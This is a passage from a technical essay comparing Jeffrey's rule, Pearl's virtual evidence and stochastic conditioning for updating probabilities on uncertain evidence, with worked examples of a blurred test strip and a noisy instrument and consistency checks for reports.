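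A report in model B can't be converted to virtual evidence if it is wider than the prior predictive distribution. With q = N(2, 4), for example, the ratio q(y)/p(y) grows without limit as y moves away from the centre. But λ(y) is the probability of an event and can't exceed 1, so no rescaling turns that ratio into a likelihood. This is the bound that Diaconis and Zabell found on the changes of opinion that conditioning can produce. Virtual evidence can always be converted to a model B report, provided the evidence was possible under the prior.

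### What "80% sure" means

Either rule can reproduce the other's results, but the conversion only helps once we know what kind of number we have. A doctor who hears "80% sure" could use 0.8 as the new probability of a positive strip, or 4:1 as the likelihood ratio. Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. According to Chan and Darwiche, whom Jacobs quotes, the rules differ in how they specify evidence. Jeffrey's rule specifies it by its effect on the reasoner's beliefs, which depends partly on what those beliefs were beforehand, while Pearl's method specifies it by its strength alone.

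Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996) name the two readings in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*. An "all things considered" report specifies the new level of belief in a proposition, as in Jeffrey's rule, while a "nothing else considered" report specifies how much that belief should shift, as with virtual evidence. The philosopher Hartry Field had proposed a similar strength parameter for Jeffrey's rule in 1978.

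Their example is about a party. We are fairly sure that if Mary goes, Bill won't. We see that Mary is very well dressed, and conclude that she is going and he isn't. Then someone tells us, without explaining why, that he has a strong hunch Bill plans to come. Goldszmidt and Pearl think it natural to assume that this person hasn't seen Mary's dress and may not know about her and Bill. We should then weigh the hunch on its own. It cancels our reason for thinking Bill will stay at home, and we end up with no firm belief about either of them, except that they probably won't both come. But if the speaker has already considered everything we know, we should accept his conclusion that Bill is going and infer that Mary is not. What we believe about Mary after hearing the same words therefore depends on what we assume the speaker knew.

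The two readings can give very different probabilities when one value of y is rare. Jacobs considers a disease with a prevalence of 1% and a test that comes out positive for 90% of ill people and 5% of healthy ones. Someone sees the result in the dark and is 80% certain that it is positive. Jeffrey's rule gives a 12% probability of disease and Pearl's gives 3%. Pearl's figure is lower because only about 6% of tests come out positive, so 4:1 evidence raises the probability of a positive result to just 20%. An observer who started from the correct base rate would end up 80% sure only if the glimpse were about 64 times as probable from a positive result as from a negative one.

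If the values of y start equally probable, the two readings give the same result. The listener who gave Olivier and Gielgud even odds and became 90% sure of Gielgud has both a new probability of 0.9 and a likelihood ratio of 9:1. The hypothesis that the reader loved Vivien Leigh falls to 0.14 under either rule. But if a radio guide had already made the listener 80% sure of Olivier, a voice with the same 9:1 likelihood ratio would make Gielgud only 69% probable, and the hypothesis about Leigh would fall to 0.33.

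This special case may explain why the readings get mixed up so often. Peng and colleagues introduce virtual evidence with the example of someone who believes with probability p that a claimed event really occurred, and they turn that belief into the ratio p : (1 − p). This conversion is correct if the person started from even odds. Otherwise, the belief already contains the person's own prior, called an interim prior, which we would have to divide out to recover the strength of the evidence.

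Wang (1993), in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, shows that introducing an unspecified proposition V can lead to either rule. Some systems give the probability of y given V, which leads to Jeffrey's rule, while others give likelihood ratios for V, as Pearl did. Wang classes both as "updating", meaning that the new information about y completely overrides the old opinion, but this is true only of the first kind. In Pearl's kind, the old opinion still affects the result. In model A, for example, the old probability of 0.425 lowers the result from 0.8 to 0.747.

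The designers of a system can avoid the ambiguity by fixing in advance what a hedge means. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic program in which a language model turns a patient's answers into structured observations and a separate module updates the probabilities of the diseases. Each answer gets a confidence weight c, which is 1 for a clear "yes" and 0.5 for "I think so". The module treats the answer as virtual evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 : (1 − c), so "I think so" counts as 2:1 in favour of the symptom, a weight of 0.8 counts as 5:1, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary conditioning. The weight measures confidence in the program's reading of the answer, not the probability that the patient had the symptom. In a test on 50 simulated patients, the program's first diagnosis was right for 78% with a small language model, compared with 60% for a larger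 model from the same family working alone. The test compared whole systems, and the average weight was about 0.9, so it doesn't show how much the treatment of hedged answers contributed.

### Pearl's objection to Jeffrey's rule

Pearl objects that Jeffrey's rule relies on an unstated causal judgement. Rigidity compares the reasoner's conditional probabilities before and after the experience, but someone still working out their new opinions doesn't yet have the second set. They have to judge in advance that the experience bears on x only through y, and that judgement comes from knowing how the evidence arose. A doctor trusts rigidity for the blurred strip because the light that reached the eye came from the strip and not from the patient. A Bayesian network represents this judgement by having no arrow between the patient's disease and the report. Goldszmidt and Pearl find the same judgement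 in ordinary speech, where a speaker who names a proposition as the "direct beneficiary" of the evidence conveys an assumption of conditional independence.

For example, suppose the technician has met the patient and is twice as likely to write "positive, 0.8" about someone who is ill as about someone who is healthy, whatever the strip looks like, while the strip still contributes a ratio of 4:1. The correct probability of disease is then 0.074 / 0.492 = 0.150, higher than it would be after a perfectly clear positive, and the probability that the strip was positive is 0.764. A doctor who put 0.764 into Jeffrey's rule would get only 0.083, and could not find the mistake by examining that number. Someone drawing the network would be more likely to notice the problem, because they would have to decide whether to put an arrow from the disease to the note.

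The objection is a good one about method, but "hides" is too strong, because Jeffrey states the condition and says that the rule is wrong where the condition fails. Pearl's method needs the same judgement, and a reasoner who leaves a necessary arrow out of the network gets the same wrong answer.

Defenders of Jeffrey can reply that the likelihoods are often unknown, as they are for the cloth seen by candlelight. Pearl's method reduces this difficulty because it needs only their ratio. The observer estimates how much more probable a particular visual experience is if the cloth is green than if it is blue, without having to estimate the tiny probability of the experience itself. *The Value of Uncertain Evidence* favours this format partly because it keeps the uncertain evidence in the reasoner's original set of events, whereas a rival approach adds propositions about the reasoner's later probabilities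 to that set.

Still, many people could produce a likelihood ratio only by deciding how sure they now are and dividing by how sure they were before. The radio listener's 9:1 is a figure of this kind. Working it out adds a step but no information, and Jeffrey's rule could have used the 0.9 directly. For the scanner, a laboratory can measure the ratio before any patient arrives by running the scanner on strips already known to be positive or negative and counting how often each kind produces the signal. The same ratio can then be used in a clinic where positive strips are rare and in one where they are common, whereas a final opinion of 0.8 formed in one clinic would be wrong in the other.

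## Reading the distribution as the datum: stochastic conditioning

Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence both assume that y had one value and that the observer did not see it clearly. *Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Conditioning* (Tolpin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes stochastic conditioning for cases where the evidence is a distribution of y that the reasoner knows for certain. The laboratory's record that 80% of one patient's strips were positive is an example.

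One of their examples is a hospital that studies a group of patients and publishes only summary statistics for each symptom, to protect the patients' privacy. A reader can learn how common fever was but can't see any patient's record. Ordinary conditioning needs those records, whereas stochastic conditioning works from the summary to give the probability of x given that y has the distribution q.

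### Building the score from counts

Tolpin and colleagues start with a standard model of a coin. The unknown probability of heads, x, has a Beta(α, β) prior, a distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1 whose two parameters act like counts of heads and tails already seen. Each head adds 1 to α and each tail adds 1 to β, so after n tosses with k heads, the posterior is Beta(α + k, β + n − k). It depends only on the totals, not on the order of the tosses.

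The next step stretches the idea of a single observation. If a share θ of the tosses were heads, we can treat the report "y has the distribution Bernoulli(θ)" as one toss that was partly heads and partly tails. It adds θ to one count and 1 − θ to the other:

x given the report is Beta(α + θ, β + 1 − θ)

With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), a report of 80% heads gives Beta(1.8, 1.2), which has a mean of 0.6.

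An ordinary head multiplies the prior by x, and an ordinary tail multiplies it by 1 − x. The mixed toss multiplies it by

x^θ (1 − x)^(1−θ) = exp[θ log x + (1 − θ) log(1 − x)]

The expression in square brackets is the average of log p(y|x), weighted by the reported distribution. The same average works for any model, so the general score for a hidden value x is

S(x) = exp(∫ q(y) log p(y|x) dy)

and the posterior is proportional to p(x) S(x). For a discrete observable, S(x) is the weighted geometric mean of the likelihoods: the product of the p(y|x), each raised to the power q(y). If q puts all its weight on one value y₀, the average is just log p(y₀|x), so S(x) equals p(y₀|x) and we get the ordinary posterior back.

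We can also compute the stochastic conditioning posterior by taking the geometric mean of the ordinary posteriors p(x|y), weighted by q, and rescaling it to add up to 1. Jeffrey's rule takes their arithmetic mean with the same weights. Jacobs studies stochastic conditioning under the name variational free energy, which comes from a theory of how the brain corrects its predictions, and finds that it can move the model's predictions away from q.

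### Closeness to the reported distribution

The score is largest for the value of x whose predictions come closest to q in KL divergence. To prove this, add and subtract log q(y) inside the average:

log S(x) = ∫ q(y) log q(y) dy − ∫ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y|x)] dy

The first integral doesn't depend on x, and the second is the KL divergence of q from p(y|x). S(x) is therefore proportional to exp[−D(q‖p(y|x))]. If p(y|x) equals the reported distribution q for some value of x, the divergence there is zero and S(x) is at its maximum. The posterior may still peak elsewhere, because it also depends on the prior.

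In model A, the reported 80% lies 0.044 nats from the 90% predicted for a patient with the disease and 0.335 nats from the 40% predicted for one without it. The scores are

S(disease) = 0.9^0.8 × 0.1^0.2 = 0.580

S(no disease) = 0.4^0.8 × 0.6^0.2 = 0.434

p(disease | report) = 0.05 × 0.580 / (0.05 × 0.580 + 0.95 × 0.434) = 0.0657

This is lower than the 0.0864 from Jeffrey's rule and the 0.0813 from virtual evidence at 4:1.

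The prior now stays at 0.05 when the reported share of positives is 68.8%, which is equally far from both predictions. A report of 42.5%, which leaves the prior unchanged under Jeffrey's rule, lowers the probability of disease to 0.026. This makes sense for repeated tests on one person, because someone whose strips are positive 42.5% of the time looks very much like a healthy patient.

### The plain average as a rival

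A simpler score would average the likelihoods themselves instead of their logarithms:

R(x) = ∫ q(y) p(y|x) dy

Tolpin and colleagues say that this alternative often comes up in discussions. According to Munk and colleagues, Yao (2022) proposed the same score in *Bayesian inference with uncertain data of imprecise observations*.

R(x) is the virtual-evidence likelihood of x with q replacing λ, so it again gives 0.0813 for the medical test. This suits Yao's subject, imprecisely observed quantities.

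The two scores belong to one family, the power means:

M(x) = [∫ q(y) p(y|x)^α dy]^(1/α)

Setting α to 1 gives the plain average, and letting α approach 0 gives the geometric mean. Every member of the family reduces to the ordinary likelihood when q is a point distribution, so we can't choose between them by checking that they agree with ordinary conditioning. The table shows the results some of them give for the medical report, and which coin they score highest when 60% of a long series of tosses are heads.

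| Power α | Probability of disease (80% positive) | Highest-scoring coin (60% heads) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.041 | 55% heads |
| 0 (stochastic conditioning) | 0.066 | 60% heads |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 69% heads |
| 1 (plain average) | 0.081 | 100% heads |

Tolpin and colleagues prefer the geometric mean partly because of its link with KL divergence, which the plain average lacks. For a coin with bias x, the plain average is 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x). This is highest when x = 1, meaning the coin always lands heads, even though the record is 40% tails. With other powers, the best fit is also a distorted version of the record. *On generalized Cramér-Rao inequalities, generalized Fisher informations* (2012) describes the same effect for a related family of likelihoods, where the best fit is the data distribution raised to a power and rescaled.

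This argument is strong when q records frequencies, and work on scoring forecasts strengthens it. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true probabilities, and local if the score depends only on the probability given to what happened. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) notes that with more than two possible outcomes, the logarithm is essentially the only rule with both properties. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) shows that the average extra penalty for stating other probabilities under that rule is the KL divergence. So anyone who wants to compare each x with the reported frequencies, using only the probabilities that x gives to the observed values, has little choice but to average logarithms.

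The argument does not apply if q expresses doubt about a single toss. Someone who glimpsed one toss and has 60:40 evidence for heads has not seen any tails. A coin that always lands heads makes that evidence most probable, so the plain average gives the right answer.

Tolpin and colleagues also argue that the geometric mean treats the possible draws of y more equally. With a large positive α, values of y that x makes probable dominate the score, and with a large negative α, improbable values do. We can make this precise by asking how much the score changes when p(y|x) rises by 1% for one value of y. It rises by a percentage equal to

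q(y) p(y|x)^α / ∫ q(y′) p(y′|x)^α dy′

At α = 0 this is simply q(y), so each value counts in proportion to its share of the report.

Treating all draws equally isn't always desirable, though. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so a few draws that x makes very improbable can greatly lower its score. Suppose that a test never gives a positive result for a healthy person and that q gives "positive" a weight of 0.01. The score for "no disease" is then zero, and the patient is certain to be ill. This conclusion is correct if one strip in a hundred really was positive, but absurd if the 0.01 only expresses a slight doubt about a strip that looked negative. In the second case, the plain average gives a probability of disease of 0.006. Statisticians who distrust part of their data sometimes choose unequal weights. *LqRT* (2019) presents a test based on a power-type likelihood,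 which weights each data point by a power of its likelihood and so reduces the influence of outliers.

### When the width of the report drops out

In model B, averaging the logarithm of the likelihood over the report N(2, 1) gives

log S(x) = constant − [(2 − x)² + 1²] / (2 × 0.09)

because the average squared distance from x to a draw from the report is the squared distance to the report's mean plus the report's variance. The 1² is the same for every x, so it cancels when we normalise the posterior. What remains is the ordinary calculation for an exact reading of 2, with a mean of 1.917 and a variance of 0.083. A report with a standard deviation of 10 would give exactly the same answer. Munk and colleagues show that this happens whenever the likelihood is normal with a fixed variance.

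| Method, for the report N(2, 1) | Mean of x | Variance of x |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule | 1.917 | 0.924 |
| Virtual evidence | 1.478 | 0.522 |
| Stochastic conditioning | 1.917 | 0.083 |

For a population of readings, it is right to ignore the width. If we know that single readings scatter around x with a standard deviation of 0.3, their average contains all their information about x. A spread of 1 suggests that the instrument is noisier than in the model, but it doesn't favour one value of x over another. The width would matter if we also had to infer the instrument's standard deviation σ. For a given x, the score is largest when σ² = (2 − x)² + 1², so a reasoner who thought x was 2 would have reason to raise σ from 0.3 towards 1.

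Ignoring the width of an error bar is a serious mistake. If a display shows "2, plus or minus 10", the true y could be almost anywhere, so the report should barely change the prior. Stochastic conditioning instead treats the report as an exact reading of 2. In one of Munk and colleagues' experiments, this mistake almost ruled out the true strength of gravity.

### The missing normalising term

For a fixed x, the probabilities of all possible reports must add up to 1, but the values of S(x) generally don't. S therefore has to be divided by its total over those reports, Z(x), to give a proper likelihood. Tolpin and colleagues prove that Z(x) is finite under a condition on the set of possible reports. The condition holds, for example, for the set of all normal distributions with one fixed variance, but fails if the variance can vary as well. Tolpin and colleagues don't calculate Z(x) during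 inference.

Munk and colleagues point out what this omission does. We can write the unnormalised product as

p(x) S(x) = [p(x) Z(x)] × [S(x) / Z(x)]

The second bracket is the proper likelihood, so leaving out Z(x) gives the same posterior as using the proper likelihood with a prior proportional to p(x) Z(x).

In model B, with reports of a fixed width, Z(x) is the same for every x and the omission is harmless. In model A it isn't. Suppose that the laboratory could have reported any share of positives from 0 to 1, and measure the reports uniformly over that range. Then Z(x) is

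(a − b) / log(a/b)

where a and b are the probabilities of a positive and a negative strip given x. This comes to 0.364 for a patient with the disease and 0.493 for one without it. Leaving out Z(x) is equivalent to starting with a prevalence of 3.7% instead of 5%. With Z(x) included, the probability of disease after the report is 0.087 instead of 0.066.

That correction depends on choosing a uniform measure over the reports, and nothing in the original model determines that choice. The reasoner has to specify what other distributions could have been reported and how probable they were under each x. Saad (2026), in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, finds a similar problem in probabilistic programming languages, which let users multiply a prior by almost any weight. The program always defines some calculation, but it may not correspond to conditioning on an observation.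 Conditioning on an event of probability zero makes sense only as part of a rule that covers every value the observation could have taken.

The difficulty disappears if the report is a count. The probability of k positives in n strips is the number of possible orders multiplied by S(x)^n. These probabilities sum to 1 over k for every x, and the number of orders doesn't depend on x, so it cancels when the posterior is normalised. Raising the unnormalised score to the power n therefore gives the exact posterior.

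### How many observations is a distribution worth?

The score as Tolpin and colleagues define it counts the whole report as one observation. In the coin example, θ and 1 − θ add 1 to the total count whether the 80% came from five tosses or five million. Jacobs notes the same property: repeating a set of evidence any number of times leaves the update unchanged. But for actual test strips the number matters enormously:

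| Strips tested, 80% positive | Probability of disease |
|---|---|
| Counted as 1 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 0.184 |
| 10 | 0.490 |
| 20 | 0.946 |
| 100 | more than 0.999999 |

A laboratory that had tested 100 strips would have almost conclusive evidence of disease, but the single-observation score would raise the probability of disease only slightly above the prevalence. Tolpin and colleagues nearly make this point when they discuss computation. Statisticians with a very large data set of K observations often estimate its log likelihood by averaging the log likelihood over a small random sample and multiplying by K. Stochastic conditioning uses the same average without multiplying by K, and Tolpin and colleagues remark that this is the only difference.

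The weight of 1 also fits poorly with their explanation of what it means to observe a distribution. For a discrete y, they say it means observing the proportions that infinitely many draws would produce. Infinitely many draws with the same x would leave no uncertainty about x in either of our models. The score makes more sense if each x can produce a range of distributions scattered around p(y|x), and the reasoner has seen one of them. The weight then measures how tightly those distributions cluster. Munk and colleagues object that this amounts to a new model, in which the report depends directly on x and the original physical relationship between x and y loses its meaning.

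When we know the sample size, we should normally use it as the weight, unless the draws aren't independent given x. If something in one patient's blood keeps causing false positives, we learn much less from 100 strips than we would from 100 independent tests. A share of 80% is a reason to suspect such dependence, because it matches neither of the model's predictions.

One of Tolpin and colleagues' case studies does condition on many draws. It predicts the total population of 804 municipalities in New York State in 1960. In a 1983 study, the statistician Donald Rubin estimated this total from samples of 100 municipalities, but he published only summary figures for each sample, such as the mean, standard deviation and quantiles. Tolpin and colleagues turned the quantiles into a distribution, conditioned a log-normal model on n draws from it, and predicted the total.

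| | 95% interval from the summary (millions) | Rubin's best interval from the full sample (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| First sample | 9.6 to 17.2 | 6 to 20 |
| Second sample | 12.1 to 28.1 | 10 to 34 |

The true total was 13.8 million, which lies inside all four intervals. The new intervals are narrower even though they use less information. This may be partly because the prior for the mean came from the same summary figures, so the model used the sample twice. Two intervals are also too few to show whether the method captures the true value 95% of the time.

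Some distributions have no sample size because they don't come from a sample. For example, *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (Tolpin and Dobkin, 2021) uses stochastic conditioning to model people whose preferences are themselves distributions, such as going to one bar 55% of the time and another 45%.

In *Catalytic Priors*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) build a prior for a complex model by generating artificial observations from a simpler one and weighting them so that together they count as τ real data points. With an unlimited supply of artificial data, this prior is proportional to the stochastic-conditioning score raised to the power τ. They suggest choosing the τ with the best estimated predictive performance, giving τ a prior of its own, or, most simply, setting τ to the number of parameters in the complex model. For a one-parameter model, this last option gives a weight of 1, as in Tolpin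 and colleagues' definition. But Huang and colleagues use a low weight because their data are artificial, and that reason doesn't apply to a laboratory's record of 100 real tests.

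## Which reading a report supports, and what a wrong reading costs

The three rules give different results for the same two notes, "positive, 0.8" for the test strip and "2, plus or minus 1" for the instrument.

| Rule | Model A: probability of disease | Model B: mean of x | Model B: 95% interval for x | Model B: probability that x is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, no report | 0.050 | 1.000 | −0.96 to 2.96 | 50% |
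| Jeffrey's rule | 0.086 | 1.917 | 0.03 to 3.80 | 17% |
| Virtual evidence | 0.081 | 1.478 | 0.06 to 2.89 | 25% |
| Stochastic conditioning | 0.066 | 1.917 | 1.35 to 2.48 | 0.07% |

In model A the choice of rule hardly matters, since the patient is probably healthy in every row. It matters a great deal in model B, where the probability that x is below 1 is one in four under virtual evidence and less than one in a thousand under stochastic conditioning.

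The arithmetic can't show which reading is right, but some readings can be ruled out. Ordinary conditioning would give the right answer in a larger model that included the cause of the report. If no such model could have produced the reported distribution as the reasoner's new opinion about y, then either Jeffrey's rule is the wrong way to use that distribution or the original model is wrong.

### The event behind a single report

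Diaconis and Zabell's theorem covers one change of opinion at a time. A new distribution can come from conditioning if and only if it never exceeds some fixed multiple of the old one. The proof also shows how improbable the evidence must have been under the old distribution.

Let p(ω) be the old probability of a combination such as "disease, positive", and p′(ω) the new one. If the change came from conditioning on an event e, then

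p(e) p′(ω) = p(ω and e) ≤ p(ω)

so the ratio p′(ω)/p(ω) can't exceed 1/p(e). Conversely, suppose that the ratio never exceeds a number B. We can then invent an event that occurs with probability p′(ω)/(B p(ω)) in each combination. Its overall probability is 1/B, and conditioning on it gives p′.

The prior probability of the evidence therefore can't exceed 1 divided by the largest ratio. In model A, Jeffrey's rule with q(positive) = 0.8 has a largest ratio of 1.882, so the evidence had a prior probability of at most 53%. This limit is mild, but it becomes severe when one value of y is rare. For the disease with 0.1% prevalence, only 1.1% of strips come out positive. An opinion of 0.8 raises that probability by a factor of 73, so the evidence for it had a prior probability of at most 1.4%. If a technician writes "positive, 0.8" on 5% of all strips, the notes can't be final opinions that fit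 the model, because those strips alone would make 4% of all results positive, more than the model's 1.1%.

In model B, the ratio of the report N(2, 1) to the prior predictive distribution N(1, 1.09) peaks at 270, at y = 13.1. Anyone who adopts this report as a final opinion about y must therefore have seen something with a prior probability of at most 0.4%. For virtual evidence from a display showing 2 with an error of 1, the ratio peaks at only 1.84, which corresponds to an event with a prior probability of up to 54%. This is a further reason to doubt that "2, plus or minus 1" was a final opinion, unless something very unlikely happened in the laboratory.

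### All the reports that might have arrived

A report can pass this test on its own but fail it when taken together with the other reports from the same source. *Superconditioning* (Huttegger 2024) extends the theorem from one new opinion to a set of possible ones. The set can come from conditioning on the members of a partition exactly when the prior is an average of the new opinions, each weighted by the probability of the event that leads to it.

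Suppose that the technician only ever writes "positive, 0.8" or "positive, 0.2". The prior predictive probability of a positive strip is 0.425, so the share w of notes that read 0.8 must satisfy

0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.425

which gives w = 0.375. A laboratory can compare this with its log. If 60% of the notes read 0.8, their average is 0.56. The technician is then overconfident, or the model has the wrong rate of positives, or the notes express something other than final opinions. If the technician only ever writes 0.8 or 0.6, no weights work, because both numbers are above 0.425. Each of these notes would have passed Diaconis and Zabell's test.

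Philosophers call a version of this requirement the reflection principle, under which a person's present opinion should be an average of the opinions they might come to hold. Huttegger's version doesn't require the person to have probabilities for their own future opinions, as the usual version does, so we can apply it to an instrument's reports without assuming that anyone foresaw them. The proof covers finite and countably infinite sets of possibilities but leaves uncountable ones open. For model B, we can do the calculation directly because all the distributions are normal.

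If a set of reports fails the averaging equation, Huttegger concludes that the change of opinion could not, even in principle, have come from learning a proposition. He treats this as a sign, "at least to a first approximation", that the change was irrational. Satisfying the equation proves much less, because the events in the larger model may be mathematical artefacts that correspond to nothing the person observed. For example, a technician who picked notes out of a hat could satisfy it by writing 0.8 exactly 37.5% of the time.

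### How the reporter chose what to write

To rule out the hat, we need to know how the reports arise. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern compare updating in a small model of the quantities of interest with updating in a larger model that also includes what the reasoner might have heard in each situation. Diaconis and Zabell asked whether any larger model could justify an update. Grünwald and Halpern instead fix the larger model and ask when updating in the small one gives the same answer.

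Even ordinary conditioning can fail this test. Suppose that two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will die, and that each is equally likely to survive. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names b. In the small model, conditioning on "b will die" leaves a and c equally likely to survive, so a's chance seems to rise from 1/3 to 1/2. But the jailer must name b if c survives, and can name either b or c if a survives. If the jailer chooses at random in the second case, hearing "b" is twice as probable if c survives as if a does, so a's chance is still 1/3.

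Conditioning in the small model is right only if the jailer is equally likely to make the statement in every situation where it is true. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random. No jailer could meet it for both names, because when a survives he would have to always name b and also always name c.

Grünwald and Halpern extend the condition to reports that give probabilities. They first assume that the reports are accurate: among all occasions when the note reads "positive, 0.8", 80% of the strips are positive. They then prove that Jeffrey's rule agrees with conditioning on the report in the larger model exactly when

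p(report | x, y) = p(report | y)

Pearl's method makes this assumption about the event e. Jeffrey's rule requires both this assumption and an accurate reported number.

Jeffrey's rule can give the wrong answer even when the report is accurate. The technician in our earlier example, who had met the patient, could have reported the correct probability for the strip, and the rule would still have made the disease much too improbable. The laboratory can check accuracy by comparing old notes with strips that it later managed to read, but to check the other condition, it also has to find out which patients were ill. A related result suggests that it can't avoid this extra step. Gill, van der Laan and Robins showed that if there are finitely many possible observations, the observations alone can never refute coarsening at random in its original form.

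Grünwald and Halpern think that their condition rarely holds outside special situations, but they describe a mechanism that satisfies it when all the reports concern the same partition. In model A it works like this:

1. Choose the note, writing "0.8" with probability 0.375 and "0.2" otherwise.
2. Make the strip positive with the probability on the note.
3. Choose the patient's disease status from p(disease | positive) or p(disease | negative).

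The result has the same prevalence and error rates as model A. The steps run backwards, since in a real clinic the disease comes first and the note last, but the joint probabilities are the same in either order. Their pessimism seems excessive for a blurred strip. If the blur comes from the printing and the technician knows nothing about the patient, the condition holds. It is more doubtful for a human expert, who has usually seen more than the report mentions.

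### Widths and centres

Munk and colleagues apply the same idea to continuous measurements. They call Jeffrey's rule consistent with a model if it is possible to add the source of the report, ζ, so that the enlarged model really does give y the distribution q(y|ζ) after the report. This is possible exactly when there are probabilities p(ζ|y) such that

q(y|ζ) = p(ζ|y) p(y) / ∫ p(ζ|y) p(y) dy

for every report ζ the source could give. The right-hand side is virtual evidence with λ(y) = p(ζ|y), so a consistent set of Jeffrey reports is a set of virtual-evidence updates with the prior already included.

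Munk and colleagues say that checking this equation directly is usually intractable, so they derive simpler conditions that every consistent set of reports must meet. One concerns reports about several linked observables. The other is about variance, and it follows from a standard identity:

Var(y) = E[Var(y|ζ)] + Var(E[y|ζ])

The prior predictive variance of y is the average variance of the reports plus the variance of their centres. The variance of the centres can't be negative, so the average variance of the reports can't exceed the prior predictive variance. This makes sense because learning something about y should, on average, reduce uncertainty about it.

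In model B, the prior predictive variance is 1.09. If every report is normal with standard deviation s, the centres must have a variance of 1.09 − s², so the larger s is, the less the centres can vary. The table shows the properties the instrument would need.

| Standard deviation of every report | Standard deviation of the centres | Average movement of the centre when y rises by 1 | Probability of a centre at 2 or above |
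|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.044 | 1.00 | 17% |
| 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.92 | 16% |
| 0.7 | 0.775 | 0.55 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.08 | 0.04% |
| 1.044 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The report N(2, 1) meets the variance condition, because 1 is less than 1.09. But to give consistent reports of this width, the instrument would have to be almost unresponsive to y. If the true y were 2, its reports would be centred on 1.08 on average. Averaged over the prior, it would report a centre of 2 or above only about four times in 10,000, while an ordinary display that shows y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1 would show 2 or more about 24% of the time.

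The laboratory can tell which interpretation is right by collecting the instrument's past readings over many different values of x and looking at how they scatter. If "plus or minus 1" describes a final opinion about y, the readings should have a standard deviation of 0.3, because each has already moved most of the way back to the prior mean. If it describes noise in the display, they should have a variance of 1.09 + 1 = 2.09, or a standard deviation of about 1.45. Most real displays behave in the second way, since their makers didn't know the user's prior.

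Both the variance condition and Diaconis and Zabell's bound are worth checking, because the variance condition limits only the average across reports. An instrument could give one very vague report in ten and still satisfy it if the others were precise. Diaconis and Zabell's bound applies to each report, and in model B it excludes any normal report with a standard deviation above 1.044, however rarely the instrument gives one.

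### Statements and the rules they call for

These tests can show that a report is unsuitable for Jeffrey's rule, but not what its writer meant. Munk and colleagues approach that question by classifying the statements that might accompany uncertain evidence and proposing a rule for each.

| Form of the statement | Rule |
|---|---|
| "The value of y is 2" | Ordinary conditioning |
| Type I: "y has the density q", given some outside evidence | Jeffrey's rule |
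| Type II: "if x has this particular value, y has the density q" | Stochastic conditioning |
| Type III: "positive explains the evidence twice as well as negative" | Virtual evidence |

They present the assignments as a proposal about how one ought to treat such statements, "not fundamental truths." They argue that disagreements about the rules are really about which model the evidence calls for, and that nobody could settle this for all conceivable models and evidence at once. Agreement about a limited set of statements is a more realistic aim.

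Types I and II are easy to confuse, since both give a distribution for y. In type I, the uncertainty comes from something outside the model, such as a glimpse or an expert's judgement. In type II, the uncertainty is the variation that remains in y when x is fixed. If a type II statement gives the distribution of y for every value of x, it is a new likelihood and should replace the old one in the model. Stochastic conditioning is for when someone has recorded the distribution of y for the one value x actually had, without saying what that value was. Even then, Munk and colleagues suggest that if the model can reproduce the reported distribution exactly, it may be better to draw a sample from that distribution and use ordinary inference. They favour stochastic conditioning when the match is only approximate.

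A record of frequencies doesn't always belong to type II. Suppose that a ward has 100 patients, each tested once, and 80 strips are positive. Every patient has their own x, so we should expect

80 × 0.1059 + 20 × 0.0087 = 8.6

of them to be ill. This is Jeffrey's rule with q(positive) = 0.8, applied to the ward as a whole. If the 100 strips had all come from one patient, that patient would almost certainly be ill. Jacobs and Stein make this the main difference between the rules: Jeffrey's concerns a population, and Pearl's an individual. They derive Jeffrey's rule by updating a distribution over groups of people and then working out the proportions to expect within the group.

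In earlier work, Jacobs distinguished the rules by whether the evidence is a distribution or a predicate, which assigns a number to each value of y as λ does. In a later paper, he distinguished them by whether several pieces of evidence count as independent. Neither account contradicts Munk and colleagues' table, but each divides the cases differently, so the table is one reasonable convention among several.

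The larger difficulty is that people rarely write statements as explicit as those in the table, so someone must first decide which type a note belongs to. Munk and colleagues observe that researchers often assume a normally distributed error without specifying how it relates to the process that generated the data. They find this in estimates of the universe's expansion rate from supernovae, the masses of colliding black holes from gravitational waves, and the orbits of planets from small changes in starlight.

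### What a misreading costs

Munk and colleagues ran three experiments to see how much a wrong choice matters. They stipulated that Jeffrey's rule was correct in the first and third and that virtual evidence was correct in the second, then compared the stipulated reading with the other two. The results therefore measure the effect of departing from the stipulated reading, and can't show which rule is right for a real report.

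The first experiment has the same structure as model B, with two sets of numbers. In one setting, x has the prior N(−10, 2²), the instrument's standard error is 1, and the report is N(2, 2²). In the other, the prior is N(0, 5²), the standard error is 2, and the report is N(2, 0.5²). The formulas from the previous sections give these results:

| Rule | First setting: mean and standard deviation of x | Second setting: mean and standard deviation of x |
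|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule | −0.40, 1.83 | 1.72, 1.91 |
| Virtual evidence | −4.67, 1.49 | 1.71, 1.91 |
| Stochastic conditioning | −0.40, 0.89 | 1.72, 1.86 |

In the first setting the three answers are far apart, and in the second Munk and colleagues call them indistinguishable. Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence agree when the variance of the report is small compared with the prior predictive variance, because the prior then adds little to the report. Stochastic conditioning does not account for the width of the report, so it agrees with the other two when the report's variance is also small compared with the instrument's error variance.

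| Setting | Report variance ÷ prior predictive variance | Report variance ÷ instrument error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model, first setting | 0.80 | 4 |
| Normal model, second setting | 0.009 | 0.06 |
| Model B | 0.92 | 11 |

A reasoner can work out both ratios before choosing a rule. If both are tiny, the choice makes almost no difference, so the easiest rule to compute will do.

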